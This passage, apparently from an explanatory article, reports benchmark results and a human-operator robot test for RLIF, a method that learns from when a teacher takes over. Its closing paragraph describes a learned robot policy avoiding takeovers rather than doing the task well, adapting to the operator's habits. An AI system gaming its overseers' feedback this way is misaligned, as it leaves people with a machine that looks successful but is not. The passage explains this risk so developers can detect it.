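| Walker, 110% | 109 | 107 | 54 | 58 |
| Walker, 20% | 103 | 19 | 12 | 12 |
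| Hopper, 110% | 109 | 94 | 80 | 71 |
| Hopper, 15% | 108 | 75 | 25 | 20 |

With the worst teachers, RLIF did far better than the methods that copy corrections. Behaviour cloning without any corrections scored 54 on the pen task, 44 on Walker and 65 on Hopper, so copying a poor teacher's corrections could be worse than having none. With a good teacher, the choice is less clear. Luo and colleagues write that RLIF beat the alternatives at every level of teacher skill, but on Walker with the best teacher, HG-DAgger with randomly timed takeovers scored 113.

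RLIF's advantage depends heavily on when the teacher takes over. With random takeovers and the 20% teacher, its score on Walker fell from 103 to 19. Performance also dropped when the value function used to time the takeovers was less accurate. The "poor" teachers in the table are poor only at acting, so we can conclude little from these results about a person who is also bad at judging when to take over.

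A test with a human operator suggests that real takeovers can be timed well enough. The operator corrected a robot arm as it tried to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres. After six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets, the arm succeeded every time. After seven rounds of learning to unfold a cloth, it succeeded 95% of the time.

The main risk with RLIF is that the robot learns to avoid takeovers instead of doing the task well. A tired operator who stops intervening gives every action a reward of zero, and an overcautious one can teach the robot to avoid useful actions. If takeovers become rarer but a separate measure of success doesn't improve, the robot has probably adapted to the operator's habits. Developers therefore need to check whether finished attempts succeeded, even if the robot never trains on the results.
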